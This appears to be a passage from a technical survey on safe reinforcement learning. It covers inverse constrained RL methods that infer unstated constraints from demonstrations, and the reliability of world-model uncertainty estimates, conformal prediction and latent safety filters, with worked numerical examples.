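The agents in the last section knew what counted as a violation but not how the world would respond to their actions. Often an agent doesn't know what counts as a violation either, because nobody has written down every limit. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the danger with a simulator in which a short bridge leads to the goal. In the real world, a lion is on that bridge. An expert who knows about the lion takes a longer route, but an agent trained only in the simulator walks into it. If the agent had watched the expert give up reward by taking the longer route, it could have concluded that something was wrong with the short bridge, without knowing what.

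In *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning*, the agent knows the reward and infers the constraints from demonstrations. The demonstrators are people or programs that pursue the same reward within unstated constraints, and the agent looks for the constraints that best explain why they passed up reward. The older field of inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward itself from behaviour. Anwar and colleagues argue that most tasks consist of a goal and things to avoid while pursuing it. The goal is often easy to write as a reward, so the agent only has to infer what to avoid.

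### How a detour becomes evidence

Most of these methods assume a demonstrator who favours paths with a high reward but doesn't always choose the best one. Let ξ be a whole path, R(ξ) its total reward and C a candidate constraint. Then

P(ξ | C) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ obeys C, and 0 if it doesn't.

Z(C) is the sum of exp(β R(ξ)) over all paths that obey C, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how consistently the demonstrator pursues reward, and β = 0 means choosing at random. For N independent demonstrations, the probabilities multiply:

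P(D | C) = Πᵢ exp(β R(ξᵢ)) / Z(C)ᴺ, provided that every demonstration obeys C.

A constraint doesn't change the rewards of the demonstrated paths. It can therefore make the demonstrations more probable only by reducing Z(C), which it does by ruling out high-reward paths that no demonstrator took.

A detour is stronger evidence of a constraint when the demonstrator gives up more reward to take it. Suppose there are two routes, a shortcut and a detour that takes one minute longer. The reward is minus the travel time in minutes, and β is 0.85. A demonstrator takes the detour with probability 1 / (1 + e^0.85), or 30%, if the shortcut is allowed, and always takes it if the shortcut is forbidden, so a single detour is 3.3 times as probable under the constraint. If the shortcut saved three minutes, demonstrators who were free to use it would take the detour only 7% of the time, and a single detour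 would be 14 times as probable under the constraint.

### The fewest constraints that explain the behaviour

In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry look for the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable. Without some restriction on the candidates, the answer is useless, because the likelihood is highest when the constraints forbid everything the demonstrators didn't do. They therefore consider only constraints that each forbid a single state, action or feature, such as a type of terrain. They start with no constraints and add one at a time, each time choosing the one that rules out the largest share of the paths they would otherwise expect, from among those that no demonstration breaks.

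The method stops adding constraints when the next one would reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and predicted paths by too little. A constraint that rules out a share p of the expected paths reduces the divergence by −ln(1 − p), so with the paper's preferred threshold of 0.1, it has to rule out at least 9.5% of them. The reduction doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. If 70% of the expected paths take the shortcut, forbidding it reduces the divergence by −ln 0.3 = 1.2 whether the agent has seen one detour or a hundred, so the method classifies the shortcut as forbidden after the first.

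The simulated test used a 9-by-9 grid in which an agent crosses from one bottom corner to the other. From 100 demonstrations, the method correctly identified forbidden features, actions and states. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, it reproduced the observed behaviour closely, but many of the constraints it inferred were false. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The method divided the floor into squares one foot wide and had learned the reward from people crossing the same room without the obstacle. It correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others.

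Scobee and Sastry's method considers states one by one and requires known dynamics, which makes it impractical for a robot with continuous movements. Anwar and colleagues replace the list of constraints with a neural network that gives each state and action a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). In each round of training, the agent first learns a policy that earns as much reward as it can under the current scores. The network then raises its scores where the demonstrators went and lowers them where only the agent went. An extra term pulls the scores towards 1, so that the network forbids no more than necessary.

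Anwar and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots that could run backwards more easily than forwards. One was a half-cheetah with 18 state components, and the other was a four-legged ant with 113. The hidden constraint forbade going more than 3 units backwards from the start. On both robots, the agent learned to respect the limit and earned about as much reward as the expert. The method still keeps only one version of the constraint, which they describe as the most likely.

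### What a probability adds

The shortcut shows what a point estimate loses. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.2 to the shortcut being forbidden before it sees any demonstrations. After n detours in a row, Bayes' rule gives

P(forbidden | n detours) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3ⁿ).

Let the shortcut be worth 1 unit to the agent. The last two columns show the expected gain from taking it if a violation costs 1.5 units and if it costs 10:

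| Detours seen | Maximum likelihood | Probability that it is forbidden | Expected gain, cost 1.5 | Expected gain, cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No constraint added | 20% | 0.70 | −1.0 |
| 1 | Forbidden | 45% | 0.32 | −3.5 |
| 2 | Forbidden | 74% | −0.10 | −6.4 |
| 3 | Forbidden | 90% | −0.35 | −8.0 |

The point estimate can make an agent too cautious or not cautious enough. After seeing one detour, an agent that relies on maximum likelihood avoids the shortcut, even when a violation would do so little harm that the shortcut is still worth taking. A method that starts with no constraints allows the shortcut before the agent has seen anyone take either route, even when a violation would be harmful enough that the agent should avoid it.

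A posterior also handles careless demonstrators better. Suppose that people take a forbidden shortcut one time in ten. Three detours now raise the probability that the shortcut is forbidden to 87%. If a fourth demonstrator takes it, the probability falls to 49%. Under Scobee and Sastry's rule, that one demonstration would eliminate the constraint altogether.

*Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) introduced a method that infers a posterior over constraints. The method can learn from imperfect demonstrations and partial trajectories, including in environments with random outcomes. The paper reports that it identifies constraints more accurately than earlier methods and leads to safer policies. The agent can also use the posterior to decide which demonstration to request next, or to find a policy that performs well under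 many of the plausible constraints.

Papadimitriou and Brown's later method learns from rankings and also estimates how serious each violation is. In one test, a point moves across a plane towards a goal and loses 10 units of reward for entering an orange region and 100 for entering a red one. The agent knows the reward for reaching the goal but not the two penalties. A person sorts the demonstrations into good, bad and very bad groups. The usual model of such judgments gives the probability that a person prefers one path to another as 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the difference in their average rewards, scaled by a constant. That probability is 99.995% if Δ is 10 and almost 100% if Δ is 100, so a simple ranking hardly distinguishes a mild penalty from a severe one. Papadimitriou and Brown therefore also ask roughly how far apart the groups are. They subtract a margin from Δ, so the learned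 penalties must be large enough to offset it.

The algorithm repeatedly switches a possible constraint on or off or slightly changes its penalty. It always accepts a change that makes the rankings more probable, and sometimes accepts one that makes them less probable. The settings it passes through approximate the posterior. But it returns only the most probable setting, so the agent gets no information about the alternatives.

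### Asking for a constraint at a chosen confidence

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out a similar loss in several other Bayesian methods, which infer a distribution over constraints but return only its mean. Returning only the mean makes no difference in the shortcut table, where the only part of the posterior that affects the expected gain is the probability that the shortcut is forbidden. But the mean gives the user no assurance that the constraint is strict enough.

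CA-ICRL lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and aims to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. In the paper's example, a car is changing lanes, and φ is the fraction of people who would judge a manoeuvre safe. Because φ is unknown, a neural network compares the manoeuvre with the demonstrations and represents the uncertainty about φ with a *Beta distribution*, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. Its two parameters can be read as the numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" judgments, each plus one.

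Suppose the evidence for one manoeuvre amounts to 9 judgments that it is safe and none that it is unsafe, and the evidence for another to 99 safe and 9 unsafe. The mean of φ is 0.91 in both cases, but at 90% confidence φ is at least 0.79 for the first and 0.87 for the second. CA-ICRL plans with these lower bounds. With more demonstrations, the lower bound approaches the mean and the constraint becomes less strict.

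The user can therefore also tell whether there are enough demonstrations. If the best policy under the cautious constraint earns too little reward, the user collects more demonstrations and tries again. On a simulated walker, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues raised the required reward from 1,000 to 2,000 in steps of 200, and the method needed more demonstrations to meet the higher requirements.

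CA-ICRL was tested on five simulated robots and two highway driving tasks, with every experiment repeated 50 times. At 70% confidence, the agent broke the true constraint on fewer than 30% of paths in four of the five robot tasks. The exception was a pendulum, on which every method did poorly. On the walker at 80% confidence, the violation rate was below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and more demonstrations brought more reward. CA-ICRL also had fewer violations and more reward there than VICRL, an earlier method that learns a distribution but uses its mean. Raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward.

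This shows that the setting controls how cautious the agent is. It is harder to tell from violation rates whether 70% confidence really means 70%, because the rates measure the agent's behaviour, while the confidence is about the constraint. A constraint that is slightly too loose might lead to a violation on every path if the reward is higher near the limit, or on none if it isn't. CA-ICRL also gets its Beta distributions by training the network to make the demonstrations as probable as possible, rather than by applying Bayes' rule to a prior, so the stated confidence depends on how well that training has worked.

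### Places that nobody had a reason to visit

Suppose there is also a field behind the destination, and only one path in 1,000 would cross it even if crossing were allowed. If the agent starts with a 20% probability that the field is forbidden, 100 demonstrations that avoid it raise that probability to only 22%. The demonstrators had almost no reason to go there anyway, so the fact that they didn't is very little evidence that the field is forbidden.

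A method that adds only the constraints it needs to explain behaviour will treat the field as allowed. In Scobee and Sastry's method, forbidding it would reduce the divergence by 0.001, a hundredth of the threshold. In their grid test, the method similarly failed to infer a true constraint against moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom right corner would hardly ever make that move. The result is less predictable with a neural network. In Anwar and colleagues' method, training changes the scores only along paths that the demonstrators or the agent have taken, and scores elsewhere depend on how the network generalises.

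That does no harm while the agent has the same task as the demonstrators, because it has no reason to enter the field either. But the missing constraint matters if the agent's next destination is on the far side. An agent with a posterior can tell that its probability of 22% is almost the same as its prior, so the demonstrations gave it very little information about the field.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) apply the same idea to the reward in *Inverse Reward Design*. They treat the reward that a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wants, and not as a complete definition of it. The designer had particular training environments in mind, and chose a reward that produced good behaviour there. In their main example, a robot crosses terrain made of grass and dirt, and the designer forgets that the real terrain may also contain lava. The probability that the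 designer would write a particular reward is

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × the true reward that a robot following the stated reward would earn in the training environments).

No training environment contained lava, so the value the stated reward gives lava did not affect the robot's behaviour during training. The likelihood is therefore the same whether lava is harmless or disastrous, and the posterior for lava equals the prior.

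But uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot avoid lava. Suppose that crossing two squares of lava saves the robot 5 units, and that with probability 0.1 lava costs 10 units per square. The expected gain from crossing is 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 3, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses. The reward is a weighted sum of terrain features, so its expected value depends only on the mean weights. This is certainty equivalence again, and a robot that kept only the mean weights would choose the same route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst of a set of reward functions drawn from the posterior. In the worst case crossing loses 15 units, so the robot goes round.

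A robot that avoids everything its training environments didn't contain will be safe but of little use, because it constantly meets such things outside the laboratory. Planning for the worst case also stops the robot as completely when the chance of harm is one in ten as when harm is nearly certain.

The usual reply is that the robot can ask. In the lava example, refusing to cross gains nothing, and crossing without asking gains 3 on average. If the robot could first ask someone whether lava is harmful, it would cross with probability 0.9 and gain 5, and otherwise go round and gain nothing, for an average of 4.5. It should ask if doing so reduces its gain by less than 1.5. As with the brake test, a robot with only a point estimate would calculate that asking gains nothing. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* applies the same principle to requesting demonstrations.

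But an agent will not learn to ask by imitating experts who already know the answer. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) deals with experts who can observe something that the agent can't. A driver who knows that a bridge is closed doesn't stop to read the sign, so the demonstrations contain no examples of reading signs. The proposed method infers a posterior over rewards from the demonstrations and a prior on the cost of exploring. The designer has to supply this prior because the experts' behaviour doesn't reveal the cost of looking for information.

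### Different constraints, same behaviour

More than one constraint can fit the expert's demonstrations, even if there are unlimited demonstrations. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) infer constraints that the expert satisfies on average, such as using no more than 3 units of energy per trip. Doubling both the cost function and its limit gives the same constraint in different units, so they fix the limit and learn only the cost function.

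The method's convergence proof leaves a more serious ambiguity. The idealised version of the method repeatedly finds the best policy under the current constraint, then makes that policy infeasible unless it matches the expert's. Under certain assumptions, it ends with a policy that follows the same paths as the expert. The proof does not show that the learned constraint is the expert's, and a constraint that forbids everything the expert didn't do would also produce the right behaviour.

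In Anwar and colleagues' experiments, one comparison method did as well as theirs when the ant learned to obey the hidden limit. The difference appeared when the researchers transferred the learned constraints to two other robots: a point that earned reward for moving in a circle, and an ant with two disabled legs. Both robots performed about as well as an expert with the constraint from Anwar and colleagues' method. With the other method's constraint, neither robot broke the true limit, but both earned less than a robot that ignored constraints, because the constraint also forbade much harmless behavior.

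Constraints and penalties can be similarly hard to tell apart. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines whether an agent could treat the constraint as part of the reward and use the simpler methods of inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose that demonstrators consistently refuse a shortcut that saves one minute. Either a ban or a penalty equivalent to ten minutes would explain this. If the shortcut saves twenty minutes in a new task, an agent that has inferred the penalty will take it, but one that has inferred the ban won't. Taking it would be reasonable if the demonstrators were avoiding a toll, but dangerous if they were avoiding a lion. The agent could distinguish a ban from a penalty by watching people for whom the shortcut would save twenty minutes, which is a reason to collect demonstrations of several tasks.

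*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019) uses demonstrations of several tasks to learn a constraint they share, and handles ambiguity without probabilities. The method generates paths that are better than the demonstrated ones by the demonstrator's own objective. If the demonstrator chose the best safe path, each of these better paths must be unsafe somewhere. Suppose one of them crosses squares A and B, and a demonstration has already crossed A safely. Then B must be unsafe. If neither square appears in any demonstration, at least one of them is unsafe, but the path doesn't show which. The method learns a region that is certainly unsafe, which in the second case includes neither square. If each square independently had a prior probability of 0.2 of being unsafe, the posterior probability for B would be 0.2 / 0.36,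 or 56%, yet an agent that avoided only the certainly unsafe region could still enter B.

The states a demonstrator avoids also depend on the demonstrator's dynamics. Demonstrators avoid both states that violate a limit and states from which a violation is inevitable. A sensible driver heading toward a wall at 20 m/s won't get within 20 m of it, because the car can't stop in that distance even on a dry road. A constraint learned from dry-road driving will rule out that state, but the set of states to avoid is much larger on ice. An agent that obeys the learned constraint on a road with less grip can therefore still crash.

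An agent can also infer dynamics from experts' choices. In *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (2026), Benac, Sharma and colleagues infer a distribution over dynamics from experts who act almost optimally. Such experts try few of the available actions, which leaves gaps in the data. The researchers use these gaps as evidence, because an expert who avoids an action presumably expects it to work badly. They report better decisions in simulated environments and on data from intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. An agent that knows neither the dynamics nor the constraints would have to decide which of the two explains a choice.

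All the constraint methods described here except *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* and the penalty approach require knowing at least the main reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) write in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that researchers assume a known reward because different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues leave learning rewards and constraints together to future work. A mistake about the reward can easily produce a confident mistake about the constraint. If the detour has a pleasant view, people might take it 90% of the time even when the shortcut is allowed. Seeing three detours would then raise the probability that the shortcut is forbidden from 20% to only 26%, but an agent that assumed people cared only about travel time would put it at 90%.

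## Can an agent's own uncertainty estimates be trusted?

A distribution protects an agent only if it widens where the model is wrong. ActSafe's guarantee depends on error bands that contain the true dynamics, and Dyna-SAuR is safe only if the model is accurate wherever its ensemble agrees. The agent can't check either condition while it plans, because the outcomes haven't happened yet. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes an uncertainty estimate that is wrong from an accurate one that the planner ignores, and better planning can fix only the second problem.

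### Testing calibration

An engineer can test a model's calibration by comparing its error bands with outcomes held out of training. If the 90% bands contain only 70% of those outcomes, the model is overconfident, and the engineer can widen the bands.

*Conformal prediction* turns this test into a guarantee. Suppose a car records how much further it travelled than its model predicted in each of 99 stops. The 90th smallest of these errors is 3 m, so the car adds a margin of 3 m to its next prediction. This margin is large enough with probability at least 90% if the next stop is *exchangeable* with the recorded ones. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that observations are exchangeable if reordering them would not change their joint distribution. The next error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. For n recorded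 errors and a tolerated failure rate α, the margin is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest error. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the margin is then larger.

But both the test and the guarantee concern average coverage. Suppose 95 of 100 stops are on dry roads and 5 are on ice, and the 90% bands contain the outcome in 90 of the dry stops and none of the icy ones. Overall coverage is then exactly 90%, even though coverage on ice is zero. Checking dry and icy stops separately would reveal the problem, but only if the engineer thought to do so and the data included some icy stops.

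### When the truth is not among the candidates

Bayes' rule can only move probability between the candidates in the prior. A driver who considers only dry grip of 0.8 and icy grip of 0.2 cannot conclude that the road is wet, with a grip of 0.55. Suppose each brake test measures grip with a standard deviation of 0.1, and two tests both read 0.55. Each reading is about 20 times as probable on a dry road as on ice, so the probability of a dry road rises from 90% to 99.97%. The driver then takes the bend at 19.8 m/s, apparently without risk. On the wet road, the car needs 36 m to stop. There is a 20% probability that the obstacle is only 25 m away, in which case the car hits it.

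More brake tests would make the driver more certain of the wrong answer. A calibration test would reveal this mistake, because readings of 0.55 should be rare if the grip is 0.8.

Ensembles have a similar weakness if every network outputs a bell curve. For the car that is equally likely to skid left or right, each network predicts the midpoint with a wide error band. Because the networks make similar predictions, comparing them doesn't reveal that the predicted distribution has the wrong shape.

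### When every network makes the same mistake

Disagreement among networks measures only the errors they don't share. Suppose each network's error has a variance of 1, of which 0.9 is common to all of them. The networks' predictions then differ with a standard deviation of about 0.32, while the error of a five-network average has a standard deviation of about 0.96. Averaging a hundred networks would reduce that only to about 0.95.

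Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, tested whether world models could recognise an unfamiliar place. They trained agents in a first-person maze, then opened a sealed door onto a new room and compared the uncertainty there with the uncertainty in familiar parts of the maze. The table gives the probability that a view of the new room gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar view, so that 0.5 is no better than chance:

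| World model | Ensemble of latent predictors | Wen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| EMERALD | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| OC-STORM | 0.59 | 0.82 |

On DreamerV3, the ensemble was less uncertain about the new room than about the old ones. An ensemble of complete world models, which used three times as much compute, did even worse, at 0.21. The new room had the same walls as the rest of the maze, so the models made sharp predictions about it.

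LucidWM estimates how much experience supports a prediction. In the idealised version, the agent counts the number of times, S, that it has taken an action in a given situation. Its doubt is 2 / (2 + S), which is 1 for a combination it has never tried and 0.2 after eight tries. A neural network can't keep such a count exactly, so training raises the doubt wherever the data don't keep it low. By the same formula, a standard DreamerV3 model treats every transition as if it had been tried 198 times.

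In another test, Wen and colleagues replaced the actions in imagined trajectories with random ones. The uncertainty estimated by DreamerV3's latent ensemble changed by only −9% to +4% on four tasks, while LucidWM's rose by 30% to 133%. These results come from the developers of a rival method, and ensembles did much better on some of the other world models. On OC-STORM's walker task, for example, the ensemble's uncertainty quadrupled. Still, the results show that an ensemble's models can agree closely, and so give a low uncertainty estimate, in situations absent from their training data.

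### When errors build up over a long prediction

Even a correct estimate of the error in one step says little about the error after fifty. Suppose a model's one-step error is at most ε, and one further step multiplies any existing error by at most L. After k steps the error is at most

ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

With ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, this bound rises from 0.1 at L = 0.9 to 0.5 at L = 1 and 11.6 at L = 1.1. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for latent world models.

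Old errors fade when L is below 1, but a model can achieve this by pulling every prediction towards the states it was trained on, which makes its one-step error large in unfamiliar places. Suppose the true state stays at 5, and three networks trained on states near 0 predict that each step multiplies the state by 0.75, 0.8 and 0.85. A trajectory that follows their average moves steadily towards 0. Between the first step and the eleventh, its error grows from 1 to 4.6, while the standard deviation of the three predictions falls from 0.20 to 0.02. If the factors were 1.15, 1.2 and 1.25, the trajectory would also move away from the true state, but the disagreement would grow and warn the agent.

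In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found the former pattern in Dreamer's recurrent latent model. They trained the model from camera images on four simulated tasks (cart and pole, half-cheetah, hopper and walker), with five runs of a million steps per task. They tested one version with continuous random latent variables and another with discrete ones, as in later versions of Dreamer.

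For each run, they also trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the next latent state, and collected 50-step trajectories from 1,000 starting points. They used the ten states in these trajectories where the networks disagreed least as familiar starts, and the ten where the networks disagreed most as unfamiliar starts. They then ran the model ten times from each start, which gave 500 trajectories per setting over the five runs.

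To measure the true error, they added a decoder that converts latent states into body positions, carried out the imagined actions in the simulator from the same physical starting state, and compared the positions at every step. When the model imagined the future without new observations, the error grew from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. But the disagreement stayed low throughout from familiar starts, and from unfamiliar ones it started high and quickly fell to the same low level.

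The model also consistently predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator, over 5,000 trajectories in each setting. Berger and colleagues plot this overestimate but don't give its size in the text. They suggest that the imagined trajectories drift towards familiar parts of the latent space, which appear to coincide with high-performing behaviour in tasks that give frequent rewards. When the model received a new observation at every step, its reward predictions were accurate and its position errors stayed low or fell, so a poor decoder is unlikely to explain the results.

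Some of the early fall in disagreement may be due to how the starts were chosen, since values chosen for being extreme tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. But this selection effect can't explain why disagreement stayed flat from familiar starts while the error grew.

For comparison, Berger and colleagues examined an Infoprop ensemble that predicts the physical state of a half-cheetah. From an unfamiliar start, its predictions became visibly unstable, whereas the latent model's trajectory settled into familiar patterns of movement. This comparison uses two-dimensional plots of example trajectories, and they describe what they saw as "observations rather than definitive findings". They did not repeat the 500-trajectory measurement for the physical-state ensemble. There is therefore stronger evidence that disagreement fails to track error in the latent model than that it tracks error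 in the physical-state model, or that attraction to familiar regions causes the failure.

In *SmallWorlds* (2025), a model called MoSim had low error over short predictions, but its error grew exponentially over long ones. Three other models drifted less, possibly because they gradually lose information about the starting state and rely on general patterns in the dynamics instead. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports that epistemic uncertainty worked well for a model that predicts physical states. The model, of the four-legged robot ANYmal-D, used this uncertainty to cut off imagined trajectories in training and was still accurate to about 0.08 radians per joint after 160 steps. The baseline with a fixed cut-off had collapsed by step 96.

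### A safety filter that uses latent uncertainty

Latent uncertainty can still improve safety. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, present UNISafe, a filter that treats high uncertainty as a kind of failure. It uses a Dreamer world model, a classifier that recognises known failures, and an ensemble of five networks (ten in the simplest task) that predict the next latent state. The safety margin of a latent state z with uncertainty u is

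margin = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where ℓ(z) is negative if the classifier recognises a failure, κ is a positive constant and ε is the highest acceptable uncertainty. The margin is therefore negative if the robot is failing or if the model is in unfamiliar territory.

The filter learns a value function, which gives the worst safety margin the robot would reach even if it did its best to stay safe. Before each action, the filter predicts the next latent state. If that state's value is too low, the filter switches to a backup policy it has also learned.

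The team uses conformal prediction to set the uncertainty threshold ε. It computes a high quantile of the uncertainty for each familiar trajectory held out of training, then chooses ε so that the same quantile for another familiar trajectory will rarely exceed it. It ranks whole trajectories because successive steps within one are not exchangeable. The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data, but it doesn't limit how many unfamiliar transitions get past the filter.

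In a simulated driving task, the training data contained 1,000 safe trajectories and no failures, yet the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. But raising the filter's threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states it recognised to 43%.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The team tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions. Trials that ended in neither success nor failure ran out of time:

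| Filter | Success | Failure | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 7% |
| COMBO, general pessimism without uncertainty estimates | 47% | 41% | 55% |
| Known failures and predicted noise | 64% | 25% | 39% |
| Known failures and epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 38% |

The last two rows are close to the fair comparison that the tests of ActSafe and SBSRL lacked. Both filters overrode about the same share of actions, but the one that used epistemic uncertainty had fewer failures and more successes. COMBO overrode more actions than either without reducing failures. So the benefit came partly from how the filter chose which actions to override.

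When the team replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower, a real robot arm also failed less often with UNISafe than with the filter for known failures. But UNISafe still failed in a fifth of the block-pulling trials, and Seo and colleagues don't claim a guarantee for the whole system. They acknowledge that the model can also be wrong in familiar situations, and that its bell-curve predictions may not suit systems with several distinct outcomes.

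### A boundary around what the model knows

*Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, AAAI 2026) adds an ensemble of five small networks to DreamerV3 and uses their disagreement to improve learning. Each network predicts the encoded form of the next image, and the variance of their predictions serves as the uncertainty estimate. The agent earns a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so it explores places where the model can still improve.

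The agent uses the same measure to choose which imagined trajectories to learn from. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the uncertainty at each step of imagination, and flags a state if its uncertainty is more than two standard deviations above the mean for that step. If it flags a quarter or more of the states in a trajectory, it discards the trajectory.

On a simulated highway, the new agent travelled 502 m per episode, compared with 391 m for DreamerV3, and earned 27% more reward. Exploration and filtering each helped in separate tests. On six control tasks, the average score rose from 457 to 608. But the new agent did not drive more safely. Its crashes were more severe, with a crash intensity of 3,064 compared with 2,449, and its crash intensity per metre travelled was about the same as DreamerV3's, at 6.1 compared with 6.3.

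### Do these findings conflict?

Liu and colleagues found that uncertainty rises with the length of imagined trajectories on all four of their benchmarks, while Berger and colleagues found that it stays flat or falls. Both groups used Dreamer's recurrent model, so basic architecture alone can't explain the disagreement.

The agents' goals may explain more. Liu and colleagues reward their agent for reaching uncertain states, so its imagined trajectories should head towards them, whereas Berger and colleagues' agent pursues only the task reward. The ensembles also differ in that one predicts the next encoded image and the other predicts the next latent state. A rise in average uncertainty doesn't show that uncertainty tracks error, and Liu and colleagues did not compare the two at each step. Their filter compares a trajectory only with others of the same length, so if most have drifted to the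 same familiar place by step 40, none of them will stand out.

The safety filter is easier to reconcile with *Biased Dreams*. Seo and colleagues describe a similar drift, in which the model moved the imagined car back to a safe position after it drove into a failure region missing from the training data. They therefore measure uncertainty from the state and action before the model makes this correction. A method that used only the resulting latent state identified 56% of unsafe states in the driving task. Their imagined trajectories were also shorter, at no more than 20 or 30 steps, and in use the filter checks one step ahead from a fresh observation. Berger and colleagues accept that disagreement is informative about a single step.

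A high uncertainty estimate therefore deserves attention, but a low one late in an imagined trajectory is weak evidence that the trajectory is accurate. An agent can carry uncertainty forward from earlier steps by adding it up, as Infoprop does, or by multiplying a measure of trust at each step, as LucidWM does. When Wen and colleagues used LucidWM to drop the least trusted fifth of imagined steps on one task, the error of the remaining steps fell by 32%, compared with 19% when they judged each step on its own. However, when they compared steps from all depths together on three control tasks, dropping the latest steps worked as well as using LucidWM's measure. The measure did better only when they compared steps at the same depth, where it removed up to 23% of the error.

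### When the agent's choices change the data

Conformal prediction could correct an ensemble that is too confident, but its guarantee requires new situations to resemble the recorded ones. *C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, bounds the loss of coverage by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the recorded and new distributions give to any event. If that distance is 0.3, a 90% guarantee can fall to about 60%.

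A learning agent causes such shifts itself. Suppose the 3 m margin comes from stops at 10 m/s, and the car relies on it to drive at 20 m/s. The error in stopping distance from a wrong grip estimate grows with the square of the speed, so a 3 m error becomes 12 m. The engineer can record new stops and recalculate the margin, but the new margin changes how the car drives, which changes the data again. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) calls this feedback covariate shift, because each policy depends on past observations and also determines what the agent observes next.

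Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) prove in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that conformal prediction can in theory handle any such dependence. The general method requires far too much computation, so they derive practical versions for particular kinds of shift.

An agent that estimates the risk of many policies and picks the boldest one that looks safe will tend to pick one whose risk it has underestimated, just as a planner exploits errors in its model. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) addresses this with data from a policy already known to be safe. The agent doesn't know how the world will respond to its actions, but it knows exactly how likely each policy is to take them, so it can reweight the old data by the ratio of the new policy's action probabilities to the safe policy's.

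Let π₀ be the safe policy and π the new one. The agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to min(π, βπ₀), so a smaller β keeps it closer to the safe policy. Suppose the safe policy takes a bend fast 2% of the time and the new one 50% of the time. With β = 5, the agent takes it fast 17% of the time. The method starts with a small β and raises it until the estimated risk, including a worst-case allowance for the next observation, would exceed the limit.

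In a simulated design task modelled on protein engineering, more than 80% of the proposed sequences were soon infeasible without this control. With it, the infeasibility rate followed the chosen limit, and moderate limits led to slightly better designs. The guarantee requires a safe starting policy and includes a small extra term that depends on how sensitive β is to single observations. It covers average risk over a stable range of situations. None of the main experiments tests an agent that moves through a long series of states, where each action changes which situations come next.

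### Is a bad distribution worse than a fixed margin?

Suppose an agent faces two equally common kinds of situation, and its prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in one kind and 3 in the other. It keeps a margin from a limit and fails if the error in the dangerous direction exceeds that margin:

| How the agent sets its margin | Margin where errors are small | Margin where errors are large | Average failure rate |
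|---|---|---|---|
| Correct uncertainty | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5% |
| Fixed margin | 3.3 | 3.3 | 7% |
| Uncertainty in the wrong order | 4.9 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Right order, but half as wide as it should be | 0.8 | 2.5 | 21% |

The first three agents are equally cautious on average. An accurate estimate of where the model is unreliable lowers the failure rate from 7% to 5%, but a wrong estimate raises it to 15%. A planner would make the third case worse, because it searches for plans that appear both rewarding and safe, so it would often choose situations where the margin is too small.

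The last row has the highest failure rate, but its error is the easiest to correct. A calibration test would show that the bands are too narrow, and doubling their width would give the correct margins. Rescaling can't correct uncertainty estimates that rank situations in the wrong order, such as those of the DreamerV3 ensemble, which were lower for the new room than for the old ones.

A miscalibrated distribution can be worse than a single estimate with a fixed margin, especially if the agent becomes less cautious when its estimated uncertainty is low. This is a danger when the agent predicts many steps ahead in latent space. For single steps, and for models of physical state, disagreement seems to be a better guide to error, and the block-pulling results suggest that even an imperfect estimate can work better than general caution. A fixed margin can also be unsafe, because it too is based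 on past data and can become too small when the agent changes its behaviour.

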